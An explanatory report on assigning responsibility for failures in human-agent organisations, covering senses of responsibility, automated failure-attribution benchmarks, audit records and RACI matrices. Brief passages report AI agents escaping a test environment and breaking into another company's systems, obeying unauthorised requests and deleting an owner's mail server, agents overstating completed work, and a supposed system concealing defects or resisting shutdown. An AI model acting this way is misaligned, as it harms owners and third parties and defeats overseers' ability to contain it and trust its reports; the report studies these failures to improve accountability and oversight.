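# Who answers for AI agent failures in organisations of people and agents

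## The roles in a human-agent organisation and the meanings of responsibility

In a human-agent organisation, AI agents do part of the planning, execution or checking, and people keep some of the decisions. An AI agent here means a large language model with software that lets it repeatedly plan a step, act through its tools and observe the result. Such agents already write code, sort help-desk tickets and answer customers.

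When work goes wrong in an organisation of people and agents, someone has to explain the failure, repair it and bear the consequences. It is hard to identify who that should be for two reasons. First, the work passes through many roles before it reaches a customer, and software fills some of them. Second, the word "responsible" covers several relations between an actor and an outcome, so two people can agree on every fact of a case and still disagree about who is responsible.

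### The path of a piece of work

An agent or person in the planning role turns a goal into tasks and states what counts as success. Worker agents carry out the tasks, and the quality role checks the result against the stated criteria before the work moves on. Companies already build similar systems. Anthropic describes a set of planner, generator and evaluator agents for coding sessions that last several hours. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, organised hundreds of agents into what Fortune (2026) likened to a software team. According to *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Willison, 2026), Cursor's planners create tasks, its workers execute them, and a judge agent decides at the end of each cycle whether the project is complete.

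A quality role that checks only against the planner's criteria will tend to miss whatever the planner missed. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government's industry department, lists a related risk in which each agent's output passes its own check but no agent compares the whole result with what the user wanted. Agents that share a base model may also share its blind spots.

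A human gate is a point where work stops until a named person approves, changes or rejects it. *The Last Human Gate* (2026) traces the idea to stage-gate organisation, described by Cooper in 1990, in which reviewers assess a proposal and its evidence, and their decision controls the next step. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) finds three common placements for gates around agents. A person may approve each consequential action beforehand, inspect the result before the agent continues, or step in only when a warning sign, such as an irreversible operation, halts the agent. Operators can set this separately for each task and tool. Somebody therefore decides how much freedom an agent has, and that decision matters when people later ask who let it act.

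At the executive gate, someone with authority over the whole product or organisation accepts or refuses the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after all checks. "Executive gate" is not a settled term in the literature; "release authority" and "risk acceptance" mean much the same thing. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (Wang and Liu, 2026) uses "responsibility anchor" for a person or formal organisational role with the authority to accept or reject residual risk, and distinguishes this authority from technical permission. An administrator may be able to merge code into a product without having the authority to accept the business risk of running it.

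The provider is the outside company that supplies the model, agent or tool. The deploying organisation puts the agent to work and sets its permissions. These roles can overlap. Where a vendor runs the agent or its model, Reid and colleagues treat the vendor and customer as jointly deploying one agent.

### An order system with a missing case

Wang and Liu illustrate their argument with a shop's order system. At first an order is either "active" or "cancelled", and "cancelled" covers both orders the customer called off and orders the system closed because the time limit for payment ran out. The shop wants to keep "cancelled" for the first kind and call the second "expired". In the code this looks like one new value and a few extra branches, and agents can quickly carry it through the payment service, the tests and the documentation. But the change leaves questions open. Wang and Liu ask, for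 example, what should happen when a successful payment arrives after the time limit.

Suppose that nobody answers it. (The failure that follows is invented for illustration.) The head of the product gives the goal to a planning agent, which breaks it into tasks and writes success criteria, none of which covers late payments. One worker agent changes the order service so that unpaid orders expire. Another updates the payment service, which still accepts confirmations from the bank whenever they arrive. Both meet their criteria. A quality agent runs the checks and passes the change, an engineer approves it at the human gate, and the head of the product accepts the remaining risk and releases it. Customers whose payment arrives just after the limit then lose their money and receive no order.

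### Five things that "responsible" can mean

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) follows the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart in separating four senses of "responsibility": having a role, causing an outcome, being morally responsible and being legally liable. Having to give an account is a fifth sense.

| Sense of "responsible" | Question about the late payments | Can an AI agent bear it? |
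|---|---|---|
| Having a task | Whose job was it to define, build or check this case? | Yes, though only as a task, without a moral or legal duty |
| Having caused the outcome | Whose act or omission contributed to the charges? | Yes |
| Deserving blame | Who could have acted otherwise, could have foreseen the result, and fell short of proper care? | No |
| Having to give an account | Who must explain the charges and face judgment for them? | It can supply an explanation but cannot bear a sanction |
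| Being legally liable | Who must pay compensation or face punishment? | No |

A task sets out in advance what someone is supposed to do. According to Porter and colleagues, a properly assigned task should be clear, suit the context, be something the actor has the ability and support to do, and not conflict with the actor's other duties.

Porter and colleagues count an actor as causally responsible if the actor was *a* cause, whether or not the most important one. They suggest a test: a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set, meaning a group of conditions that together were enough to produce the outcome but would not have been enough without that element. In the shop, the planner's omission meets this test, and so do the workers' code, the quality agent's pass, the engineer's approval and the release. Since nearly everyone was a cause, the shop cannot decide who should pay from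 causation alone. People often hear "cause" as blame, so NHS England, the body that runs England's health service, advises its patient-safety investigators to avoid the word.

Blame also requires that the actor had a real choice, could have foreseen the consequences, and fell short of a moral duty or an expected standard of care. In negligence, the most common route to legal liability in common-law countries, the claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused harm, and that the harm falls within the scope of the duty. Causation is necessary in negligence but not in every form of liability, as Porter and colleagues suggest it is. An employer can owe compensation for an employee's wrong, and *What's my role?* (2024), on AI in safety-critical systems, notes that such vicarious responsibility does not require the party who bears it to have helped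 cause the harm.

That leaves giving an account. Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, report a distinction that the political scientist Richard Mulgan draws. Responsibility covers internal matters: personal culpability, morality, professional ethics. Accountability is external, and consists in somebody else calling an actor to account, demanding a justification and possibly imposing a sanction. The process has three phases in the scheme they take from Schillemans. The actor gives information about what happened, the two sides debate it, and the party asking reaches a judgment. (Responsibility matrices, which managers use to assign activities, similarly separate the people who do the work from the one person who answers for it.)

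The Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI, as *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) summarises it, also has five types of responsibility, but it includes accountability in moral responsibility and adds trustworthiness as the fifth. Mulgan's division, which keeps the two separate, is more useful for the shop, because the head of product may owe customers a full explanation while deserving little blame, and the engineer may deserve some blame that nobody asks them to answer for.

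### The problem of many hands

When many people contribute to a bad outcome, it can be impossible to trace it fairly to any one of them. Ethicists call this the problem of many hands, and Porter and colleagues regard AI as an especially severe case of it. It differs from the "responsibility gap", a term that Andreas Matthias coined in 2004 and that *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) takes up. A responsibility gap opens when a machine behaves in ways its maker could not foresee, so that the maker lacked the control that blame requires. Late payments are an ordinary event in any shop, and several people could have anticipated them. They are a problem of many hands because each party handled only part of the work.

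Human organisations soften the problem with hierarchy, because the chain of command determines who bears final responsibility. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that systems of many agents lose this help. The orchestrator, the agent that hands out the work, has nominal authority but sees little of the other agents' reasoning, while the sub-agents control their own operations but lack the wider context. The paper concludes that no attribution mechanism exists inside such a system, which seems too strong. Reid and colleagues treat attribution as difficult work in which investigators may have to reconstruct a chain of actions afterwards. They accept that some outcomes arise only from the interaction of agents and have no single point of failure. The shop comes close to this, because each worker's code is correct by its own criteria and the charges arise from the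 combination.

Some of the people who contribute to an agent's failure may work outside the organisation. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), an analysis of the EU's AI Act, finds that outside developers often build the tools agents depend on, and that the Act treats these developers as neither model providers nor system providers, so the law can miss a contributor altogether. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) presents case studies in which agents obeyed unauthorised requests, identity spoofing succeeded and bad behaviour spread from one agent to another. It concludes that responsibility in such systems is neither clearly attributable nor enforceable under current designs, and leaves open whether the agent's owner, the user who triggered the action or the deploying organisation should bear it.

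### Why the chain ends at a person or a legal entity

No legal system recognises an AI system as a legal person, so an agent cannot hold legal duties or owe damages, even if it had the task and its output was a cause of the failure. Porter and colleagues also deny that an AI system is a moral agent, because it cannot choose not to act as it does. The law does recognise companies and public bodies as persons, and they act through human members who do have a choice.

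DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, adds a practical argument that does not depend on any view about machine minds. The threat of a sanction influences human employees before they act, because they know they may lose their job or professional reputation, but an agent has neither to lose. Engineers can retrain it, restrict its tools or shut it down, but these measures change an artefact, while people and institutions bear the consequences of the failure. His example is an incident of July 2026, in which an agent under test at OpenAI escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No person directed each of its roughly 17,600 actions, but people at OpenAI had set its objective, reduced its refusals and relied on containment that failed.

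DeBardeleben grants that future systems might come to care about consequences, but doubts that anyone should want this, since a system with a stake in its own survival would have a reason to conceal defects or resist shutdown. Cranefield and Oren are more hopeful. They think a rational software agent would put more effort into goals for which it might face sanctions, and they imagine rescue robots that explain a late delivery to a human operator after an earthquake. The operator gives the robots a new rule about how old a map may be, but punishes none of them. When drones later break down because he postponed their maintenance, his supervisor traces the fault to him. The robots take part in the information phase and the debate, and the judgment results in new instructions for them. This is valuable for learning from failures, but it doesn't settle who bears the loss.

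Current frameworks therefore assign responsibility only to people and legal entities. Reid and colleagues want an identifiable party to answer for each agent's actions, for the business process it executes and for the guardrails around it. Wang and Liu allow an organisation to record an agent as the executor of a change, but only a person or institution may accept the residual risk. They note that existing governance frameworks likewise assign duties to natural persons, companies and public authorities. Wang and Liu do not rule out that a future legal system might give AI systems legal personality.

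### When a delegated task comes back

Research on software agents had a formal answer to part of this problem well before language models. Dignum and Dignum (2018), in *A Logic of Agent Organizations*, define a "supervising duty". They begin with the notion of initiative: a role has the initiative for a goal if an agent playing that role will eventually attempt the goal, or attempt to put another role in charge of it. Take supervising roles *Z*, a group of agents *V* who work under them, and a goal φ, and let *A* be the statement that *V* attempts φ. The duty is then:

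$$(I_Z A \wedge \Diamond(A \wedge X\neg\varphi)) \rightarrow I_Z\varphi$$

Here *I* with the subscript *Z* means that *Z* has the initiative for whatever follows, ◇ means "eventually", and *X*¬φ means that the goal does not hold in the next state. In words, if *Z* is in charge of seeing that *V* attempts the goal, and *V* attempts it and fails, then *Z* is in charge of the goal itself again. Their example is a project leader who gives a programmer a module to write. If the programmer falls ill, whoever holds the role of leader must reassign the module or write it, because the duty belongs to the role.

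The duty covers only the return of a task and does not assign blame or compensation. Whether a task returns depends heavily on what the goal was. The shop's worker agents achieved the goals that the planning agent gave them, so under the formal definition no task returns from them to the planning agent. The head of the product wanted a change that would leave paying customers with their orders, and the planning agent did not deliver it, so that task returns to the head of the product, provided the goal really did include those customers. Dignum and Dignum call an organisation "well-defined" when some role has the initiative for every objective the organisation desires. A shop in which no role was ever in charge of late payments fails that condition even before its agents start writing code.

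## Finding the step where a failure began

Before the shop can decide who answers for the late payments, it has to find where the work went wrong. Failure attribution is the search for the agent and the step that caused a task to fail. Developers mostly do this by hand, reading the log after a failed run. Since 2025, researchers have tried using language models to read the logs instead.

An investigator or a language model starts with a description of the task and the trace of the failed run. A trace is a numbered record of what the agents did, usually with one action per step. The investigator or model then identifies the step that made the run fail and the agent that took it, often with a sentence giving the reason. Sometimes the investigator can also compare the run with the correct answer, which developers often have when they test a system but usually lack after a failure in live use.

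### Two definitions of the decisive step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, look for the earliest decisive error. An error is decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. Let $F(\tau)$ be 1 when a run $\tau$ fails and 0 when it succeeds. Let $\tau^{(t)}$ be the run that results when somebody replaces the faulty action at step $t$ with a correct one and the later steps adjust to it. The step they want is then:

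$$t_{\text{error}}=\min\{t : F(\tau)=1 \text{ and } F(\tau^{(t)})=0\}$$

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look instead for the point of no return, the earliest step after which every way of continuing the run ends in failure. If $\tau_{\le t}$ is the run up to and including step $t$, $\sigma$ is a possible continuation, and $\oplus$ joins the two, this is:

$$t_{\text{lost}}=\min\{t : F(\tau_{\le t}\oplus\sigma)=1 \text{ for every feasible } \sigma\}$$

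The two definitions can disagree when a later agent had the job of catching the mistake. Suppose (this example is invented too) that the shop asks its agents to choose the time limit for unpaid orders, and that the contract with the bank allows the bank 60 minutes to confirm a payment. The trace has four steps:

1. The planning agent asks a worker to find the bank's confirmation time, and asks the quality agent to check the figure against the contract.
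2. The worker reports 30 minutes.
3. The quality agent passes the figure.
4. A second worker, which has no access to the contract, sets the limit to 30 minutes.

Correcting either step 2 or step 3 would have saved the run, so both errors are decisive. Zhang and colleagues' rule selects the earlier error, which was the worker's. Chen and colleagues' rule selects the quality agent's error at step 3, because the wrong limit became certain only then. After step 2 the run was still recoverable, since the quality agent had the contract and an instruction to use it.

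Chen and colleagues intend this result, because they want to attribute a failure to a verifier that misses an error it was assigned to catch. The answer therefore depends on how the organisation divided the work. If the planning agent had never told the quality agent to open the contract, the point of no return would move back to step 2, and both definitions would identify the worker. An investigator might then ask whether leaving out the check at step 1 was itself a mistake.

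Deciding whether a recovery was "feasible" also takes some judgment. A language model's output varies from run to run, so almost any recovery has some chance of happening. If every possible recovery counted as feasible, the point of no return would often move towards the last step. Annotators have to decide which recoveries an agent could reasonably have made, given its role.

When someone is trying to establish who is responsible for a failure, the earliest decisive error shows where the wrong content came in, and the point of no return shows which safeguard failed to stop it. A company that uses only the first definition biases its findings towards the people who run the work, while using only the second biases them towards the people who run the checks.

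### The first tests, in 2025

Zhang and colleagues also built Who&When, a collection of failures that most later work uses. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems. An algorithm assembled 126 of these systems as teams, each for a single question, and their logs have at most ten steps. Engineers designed the other system, Magentic-One, by hand, and its logs have up to 130 steps. The tasks are practical questions that require agents to browse the web and read files.

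Three experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each log, which took about 84 hours in total, or 27 minutes a log. Each expert was unsure of 15 to 30 percent of their own labels. The group then discussed the doubtful cases and reached a consensus.

Zhang and colleagues then gave the logs to GPT-4o in three ways. The figures below are averages over both kinds of system, and over tests where GPT-4o was and wasn't given the correct answer to the task.

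| Method | What the model does | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | Reads everything, then names an agent and a step | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | Reads forward and stops at the first step it judges mistaken | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Halving the log | Picks the half with the mistake, then repeats on that half | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random choice | | 20.6% | 11.6% |

When the model read the whole log at once, it could compare what the agents did, but it was worse than chance at finding the exact step. Reading step by step made it focus on one action at a time, but it had to judge each action before seeing what followed. All three methods got worse as logs grew longer, and they almost never found the exact step in logs of more than 90 steps.

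The methods did better on less demanding tasks. When Zhang and colleagues accepted any answer within five steps of the right one, the whole-log method succeeded on 43 percent of the Magentic-One logs. When they combined the attributions from all those logs, every method correctly identified the agent that made the most decisive errors. So even weak attributions could help a developer choose which component to improve, though they were too unreliable to support a finding about a single incident.

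### Fuller traces and newer models

Chen and colleagues thought that incomplete logs were part of the difficulty. Who&When records what agents produced but omits much of what they received, such as their instructions and the exact messages. By Chen and colleagues' count, a developer could not reliably find the cause from the outputs in at least 21 percent of its cases. Their own benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failed runs from three systems, one of which writes code. It includes each agent's inputs, the tool calls, the system's configuration and a working copy of the system that investigators can rerun.

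On these full traces, an attribution agent built on GPT-4o, which could look up individual steps as it needed them, found the right agent in 65.9 percent of cases and the right step in 30.3 percent. Without the inputs and the configuration it managed 54 and 17 percent. (The paper describes the step result as a 76 percent improvement, which is a relative figure; the absolute gain is about 13 points.)

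Replay helped a little more. The attribution agent proposed up to three suspect steps, reran the system to each one, changed the input there to steer the acting agent away from the mistake, and watched the next three steps. Step accuracy rose to 33.3 percent, while agent accuracy hardly changed. Because the replay stops three steps after the change, it shows whether behaviour improves locally but not whether the whole task would have succeeded, which both definitions depend on.

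In Magentic-One, the method found the exact step for only 8 percent of failures that began in the first third of the run, against 52 percent of those that began in the last third. An early mistake in dividing up the task may have no visible effect until a later agent gets stuck. Planners and orchestrators caused 18 to 29 percent of failures in the benchmark, so log reading may miss a fair number of planning errors in systems like Magentic-One. In the other two systems, accuracy changed little with the position of the error.

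*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) reports tests of much newer models on Who&When. In the short logs, Claude Opus 5 found the right agent 67 percent of the time and the exact step 51 percent of the time. In the long logs, it found the agent 82 percent of the time and the step 36 percent of the time. Other recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI found the step in 43 to 52 percent of short logs and 25 to 39 percent of long ones. These percentages are consistent with test sets of only 63 short logs and 28 long ones. With so few logs, a single long one changes a score by 3.6 percentage points, so the ranking of these models means little.

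Zheng and colleagues mainly asked why models do badly at this. A model might lack the information to find the step, or it might have the information in its activations but fail to use it in its answer. To tell these apart, they trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input, on seven small open models. With Qwen 7B on the short logs, the probe found the right step in 48 percent of cases, compared with 14 percent for the best prompt. They call this a "knows-but-won't-say" gap.

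They also tried "grafting", which connects the parts of the network whose attention focuses on the failing step to the parts that produce the answer. This raised the same model's score to 30 percent. The probes learned from labelled failures in the same benchmark, so part of their advantage may come from regularities in where annotators put the error, which a prompted model had no chance to learn.

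*CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) improves the results by reorganising the log. The method works backwards from the final result, following handoffs between agents and recurring figures or phrases. The model then receives the connected steps in detail and the rest in outline. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, the method found the right agent in 69.6 percent of all Who&When logs and the right step in 46.2 percent. On the long logs from the 58 Magentic-One runs, the same model found the exact step in two runs when given the whole log in its original form, and in 19 when given the reorganised log.

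Luo and colleagues also tested two lighter models on LongRCA, a set of 1,140 failures whose traces average 156 steps. The models were not given the correct answers. The best result for identifying the exact step where a failure began was 23.6 percent, and the method identified the right agent in about half the cases.

Current methods find the right agent about 70 percent of the time on Who&When, and the right step a little less than half the time. This is a large improvement on 2025. On long traces, they still miss the exact step more than three-quarters of the time, and a company whose agents work for hours will have long traces.

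### Right agent, wrong step

Agent accuracy is higher than step accuracy largely because naming the right agent is easier. An agent acts many times in a long run, and blaming any step taken by the agent at fault counts as getting the agent right. If a browsing agent took 20 of 50 steps and made the decisive error in one of them, a random pick among its 20 steps would always identify the right agent but would find the right step one time in 20. A model can also raise its agent accuracy by favouring whichever agent usually fails. Claude Opus 5's scores on the long logs imply that it picked the right agent but the wrong step in 46 percent of them.

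Identifying the right agent but the wrong step may be good enough for a developer who plans to rework the agent anyway. It is a serious problem for anyone who wants to name an owner, because different errors can trace back to different people. Say a worker agent in the shop uses an outdated price list at step 12 and misreads a web page at step 30. The first error traces back to the employee who should have replaced the list, and the second to the model and perhaps its provider. Choosing the wrong step can therefore send the investigation to the wrong person.

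There may also be no single right answer to where a failure began. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three experts independently mark every step they thought had helped cause the failure in 289 logs. Of the steps that anyone marked, 56.1 percent were marked by only one expert and 16.2 percent by all three. The experts had different ideas of what a correct run would look like. For instance, one might expect the agents to search the web first, while another would accept an attempt to write code.

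In and colleagues conclude that benchmarks that accept only one answer per failure count many reasonable attributions as errors, and that models are better at the task than their scores suggest. When they compared models' ranked lists of suspect steps with the experts' combined marks, most of the models did far better than chance.

Part of this disagreement comes from the instructions, which let the experts mark as many steps as they liked. Chen and colleagues' annotators had to choose one step and agreed fairly well. Before any discussion, their Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance) was 0.72 for agents and 0.64 for steps. But even if In and colleagues are right about the models, their result is discouraging for anyone hoping to find a single cause of failure in a log.

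Researchers can avoid some of the ambiguity by planting the error themselves. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a collection of 12,326 failed runs. Its builders inserted an error into each successful run and kept only the runs that then failed, so they knew what caused each failure. Yet *DeFA* (2026) notes that some of these runs, too, have more than one acceptable answer for where the failure began.

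At present, an automated attribution is a sensible starting point for a human investigator, but it is too unreliable to justify a sanction or a claim for damages without that person's investigation.

### The records an investigation needs

Chen and colleagues' comparison of full and partial traces is the best evidence that record-keeping affects what an investigator can find. Removing only the agents' inputs cut step accuracy from 30 to 19 percent. Without those inputs, an investigator cannot tell whether an agent reasoned badly or was given bad information, and different parties may be responsible for those two failures.

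Their traces come from controlled experiments, though, and a company needs more. Brömme (2026), in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, proposes a minimal record for each event that includes its type, who or what acted, the policy in force and its version, the time, a reference to the previous record, and signatures. He also states what each mechanism cannot establish. Combining the two sources and adding the model version gives four groups of records.

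| Record | What an investigator can learn from it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs of each agent, including tool calls and their results | Whether an agent made an error or received one | Whether the content was true |
| The account or key that executed each action | Which identity acted | Whether that identity had authority, and what anyone intended |
| Versions of the model, instructions, tools and policies | Which configuration produced the behaviour | Whether a different version would have avoided the failure |
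| Approvals, rejections and changes by people | Who decided, when, and under which policy | Whether the person understood the consequences |

To show who acted, the log should record the credential that the system checked when it allowed the action. In TraceElephant, software instead extracts the agents' names by matching patterns in the text, such as a message that begins with "Planner:". This works in an experiment where no agent has a reason to use another's name. But *Agents of Chaos* has shown that identity spoofing can succeed, so in a company a name at the top of a message is poor evidence of who acted.

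Versions matter because providers update models and employees edit instructions. If the shop reruns a failed task a month later and it succeeds, the shop can learn little from the result unless it knows that nothing else has changed. Recording human changes also matters, because an engineer who corrects an agent's code halfway through a run affects what happens next, and a trace that contains only the agents' steps may attribute the engineer's edit to the next agent.

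A company can protect a record by computing a hash, a short fingerprint of the file, and publishing it through an outside service. The company can then prove later that nobody has altered the file, but not that the file was accurate to begin with. Likewise, a signed approval shows that a particular key signed it, but not how closely the approver read the work. How closely approvers read becomes a pressing question when agents produce a great deal of work.

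### Keeping the evidence apart from the agents

Brömme argues that agents should not control the evidence about themselves. If the same agents do the work, write the log, hold the signing keys and report to management, a single fault or attack can damage both the work and the record of it. He assigns operations to one executive function, evidence to a second that is responsible for security or risk, and assessment of the records to a separate audit function. A small team can approximate this with separate keys, an outside auditor or an observer that can read the system but not change it.

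TraceElephant used a simple version of this separation. Software placed between the agents and the language model copied every request and response, so the agents did not have to report anything. Software of this kind records only the traffic that goes through it, so a program that acts without calling the model may leave no entry.

To detect missing entries, Brömme suggests a coverage ratio:

$$C=\frac{M}{N_{\text{expected}}}$$

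Here $N_{\text{expected}}$ is the number of events that should have left a record, and $M$ is the number of those events that have a validated record. The expected number must come from a source other than the log. Suppose the shop requires an approval for every code change, its code repository shows 40 changes, and the log contains approvals for 37 of them. Coverage is 37/40, or 0.925. Someone using only the log would see 37 approved changes and conclude that nothing was missing. Even a ratio of 1 doesn't prove that the record is complete, because the count excludes events that nobody expected. Brömme's proposal is conceptual, and he has not tested it in an organisation.

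An investigator who asks an agent what happened will usually get a fluent explanation, but the agent generates it after the event, and it may not match the process that led to the failure. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone, 2026) argues more generally that behaviour which would reveal a person's state of mind is not reliable evidence of the same state in an agent. An investigator therefore can't treat an agent's apology as evidence that it has recognised its error, or a confident denial as evidence that it was not at fault.

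Agents' reports that they have finished a task deserve the same caution. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, cites 1,750 runs by four models. One model submitted work in all of its runs, but an external check found that it had solved the task in only 44 percent of them. Under Jarmak's rule, a worker's report can make work ready for verification, but only independently observed evidence can mark it complete. An investigator can similarly treat an agent's account as a suggestion about where to look in the log.

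The difficulty remains when another agent makes the judgment. Brömme points out that an auditing agent can also be misconfigured or receive manipulated inputs, so its findings need supporting evidence too.

### Causes outside the trace

All these methods can only return an agent and a step number from the trace, and they will do so even if the real fault lies in how people set up the work. In a review of research and practitioner reports, Jarmak finds that many apparent model failures originate elsewhere in the system, and that monitoring can record failures of individual components while missing failures at the boundaries between them. In their replays, Chen and colleagues stopped after three steps, partly because many failures came from the system's design, so correcting one step would not have guaranteed success.

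In the late payments example, an attribution method given the full log might well return the step at which the planning agent wrote success criteria that left out late payments. Correcting that step would have saved the customers' orders, so the answer would be right by Zhang and colleagues' definition.

But suppose the planning agent had no permission to read the contract with the bank, the one engineer who knew about late confirmations had left in the spring and not been replaced, and the head of the product had cut the review from a week to an afternoon. The trace would contain none of this. To identify who answers for the failure, an investigator would also need the permission settings, staffing records and release schedule, and would have to ask who made the decisions behind them.

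## Assigning the failure to a planning, quality, provider or human role

*Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (Mo, Kang and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways an organisation can decide who answers for a failure. Role-based allocation assigns duties before anything goes wrong, while causality-based allocation looks afterwards at what each person did and knew.

### Allocation by role and by cause

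In role-based allocation, managers draw up a table with a column for each person involved and a row for each possible situation. Each cell gives that person's role in that situation, and the managers then allocate duties according to the role and the level of risk. After a failure, the investigator only has to find the row that matches what happened.

Causality-based allocation starts with everyone who had a part in the failure and tests each against two conditions, one about control and one about knowledge. Mo and colleagues give two versions of these conditions.

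| Version | Control condition | Knowledge condition |
|---|---|---|
| Intention and culpability | The person made a free and voluntary choice | The person actually knew the relevant facts |
| Risk and negligence | The person caused the damage | The person should have understood and avoided a reasonably foreseeable consequence |

The choice of version can determine whether someone is responsible. An engineer who approves faulty code without reading it doesn't know about the fault, so is not responsible under the intention version. Under the negligence version the engineer may well be responsible, since anyone can foresee that unread code might be faulty. An organisation would do well to choose a version before it suspects anyone.

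Role-based allocation is quick, and people know their duties beforehand, but the person named in the table may have had little to do with a particular failure. Causality-based allocation fits the facts better but tends to leave too many candidates. In one case in *Agents of Chaos*, an agent deleted its owner's entire mail server at someone else's request, without the owner's knowledge. Those who contributed include the person who asked, the agent, the owner who had not set up access controls, the developers whose software gave the agent unrestricted use of the computer's command line, and the provider that trained a model open to this kind of pressure. If an organisation has already named someone to set access controls, the investigator at least knows whom to ask first.

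### The RACI matrix and a bank's loan decisions

Most role-based schemes are variants of the RACI matrix, whose letters stand for responsible, accountable, consulted and informed. One or more responsible people do the work. Only one person should be accountable for it, and Cranefield and Oren describe that person as having "yes or no authority" over the activity. Consulted people give advice, and informed people hear about the result.

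Pitkäranta and Pitkäranta (2025), in *HADA*, drew up a RACI matrix for a bank whose software decides on short-term loans using a decision tree, which sorts applicants through a series of simple tests. HADA is a set of language-model agents through which staff and customers can question the decision tree and staff can change it. The Pitkärantas built a prototype in a test environment and ran scripted scenarios on it. The table below shows six of the matrix's eight rows and omits the customer and auditor columns.

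| Activity | Chief credit officer | Business manager | Data scientist | Ethics manager | HADA software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the model's target | A | R | I | | I |
| Adjusting the model to meet the target | I | C | A, R | | I |
| Approving deployment | I | A, R | C | I | C |
| Deciding on an individual loan | | A | | | R |
| Handling an ethics concern | I | I | C | A, R | C |
| Creating work tickets | I | C | C | C | A, R |

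In the scenario, the chief credit officer changes the bank's goal from winning new customers to reducing credit losses, and the business manager changes the model's target to match. The data scientist finds that adding the applicant's ZIP code, which correlates closely with income, reduces losses, and creates a new version of the model that the bank starts using. A customer then complains about having to give questionable information, an auditor examines the decision, and the ethics manager removes the ZIP code from the model.

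According to the matrix, the data scientist answers for the model, the chief credit officer for the target, and the business manager for both the deployment and the loan. The ethics manager, who was best placed to recognise the problem, is only told about the deployment and takes charge once somebody has raised a concern. The software's permissions would have let the ethics manager reject a new attribute, but no row assigns anyone to review attributes before release. An investigator using the matrix would probably choose the business manager, who is accountable in the two rows closest to the harm. It would be more useful to find that nobody had the job of checking for bias. The Pitkärantas present their matrix as an example, and a bank could close this gap by adding a row.

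The last row makes the software accountable for its own tickets, so if HADA sends a complaint to the wrong department, the matrix names no person who must answer for the mistake.

### Five questions that can have five answers

A matrix shows who had which duty, and a causal inquiry shows what people actually did. An investigator can combine them by asking five questions in order. (The sequence is a synthesis of the methods above, and nobody has tested it in an organisation.)

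1. Where did the error enter? The trace supplies a candidate step, which a person has to confirm.
2. Who set the conditions for it? The conditions include the goal, the permissions, the deadline, the staffing and the choice of model.
3. Who had the duty to catch it? Someone has this duty only if the organisation assigned the check beforehand and gave the checker access to the necessary information.
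4. Who accepted the remaining risk?
5. Who can repair it, both for the people it harmed and in the system itself?

When an agent made the error or missed it, the answer is the person who answers for that agent's role.

Suppose the shop has made a product manager answerable for the planning agent's plans and a test lead answerable for the quality agent's checks. The planning agent leaves out late payments. It could not have read about them in the bank contract because an administrator had denied it access. The quality agent was told to look for missing cases and found none. The head of the product accepted the release, and only the payments team can change the code that receives the bank's confirmations. The report on the failure should then name the product manager for the plan, the administrator for the denied access, the test lead for the check, the head of the product for the release and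 the payments team for the fix.

If the shop insists on a single culprit, it will correct one of these contributions and leave the others in place. It can still choose one person to explain the failure to customers, which is the main benefit of having a single accountable person. That person need not be the most to blame or make the repair.

### Six classes of failure

The answers usually show the class of failure, which suggests where to look first. The classes below draw partly on Wang and Liu's list of reasons to hold back a software change, which includes undecided requirements, work beyond the agent's authority, and claims without enough evidence. The sources contain no counts of how often organisations blame the wrong party, so the last column is a judgment about the most likely mistake.

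| Class of failure | First owner to examine | Evidence needed | Likely misassignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing requirement | Whoever answers for the planning role | The original goal, the written criteria, and the documents the planner could read | The worker whose output met the criteria |
| Inadequate test | Whoever answers for the quality role | The criteria in force and the tests that covered them | The worker who made the mistake, or the last person to approve |
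| Changed or defective model | The provider, and whoever chose the version for the deploying organisation | Versions and dates, and repeated runs on the old and new models | The provider, when an employee edited the agent's instructions in the same week |
| Excessive permission | Whoever granted it | The settings at the time, and the account that acted | The user who made the request |
| Uninformed approval | Whoever designed the human gate | What the reviewer saw, and how long the reviewer had | The reviewer |
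| Knowingly accepted risk | Whoever accepted it | A dated statement of the risk, and proof that this person read it and had the authority to accept it | The quality role that reported the risk |

A failure can belong to several classes at once. The deleted mail server involved an excessive permission and perhaps a defective model. Access controls would have prevented the deletion even if the model was defective, so the permission is the better place to start.

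### The late payments in five versions

In each of the following versions, code that mishandles late payments is released, but for a different reason.

In the first version, which is the original example, the plan never mentioned late payments. The investigation starts with the product manager, who as the planner should have foreseen them. If the head of the product had told the product manager to leave payments alone, the investigation would move up to the head of the product.

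Now suppose the plan did include the criterion that any payment arriving after the limit must either restore the order or trigger a refund. A worker agent gets the code wrong. The tests include no late payment, so the quality agent passes the change. The test lead now answers first, because the written criterion created a duty to test it. Wang and Liu discuss almost the same case and would hold the change back for lack of evidence about late payments, even if the code compiled and passed every ordinary test. The worker's mistake still needs to be fixed, but companies have a quality role because they expect workers to make mistakes.

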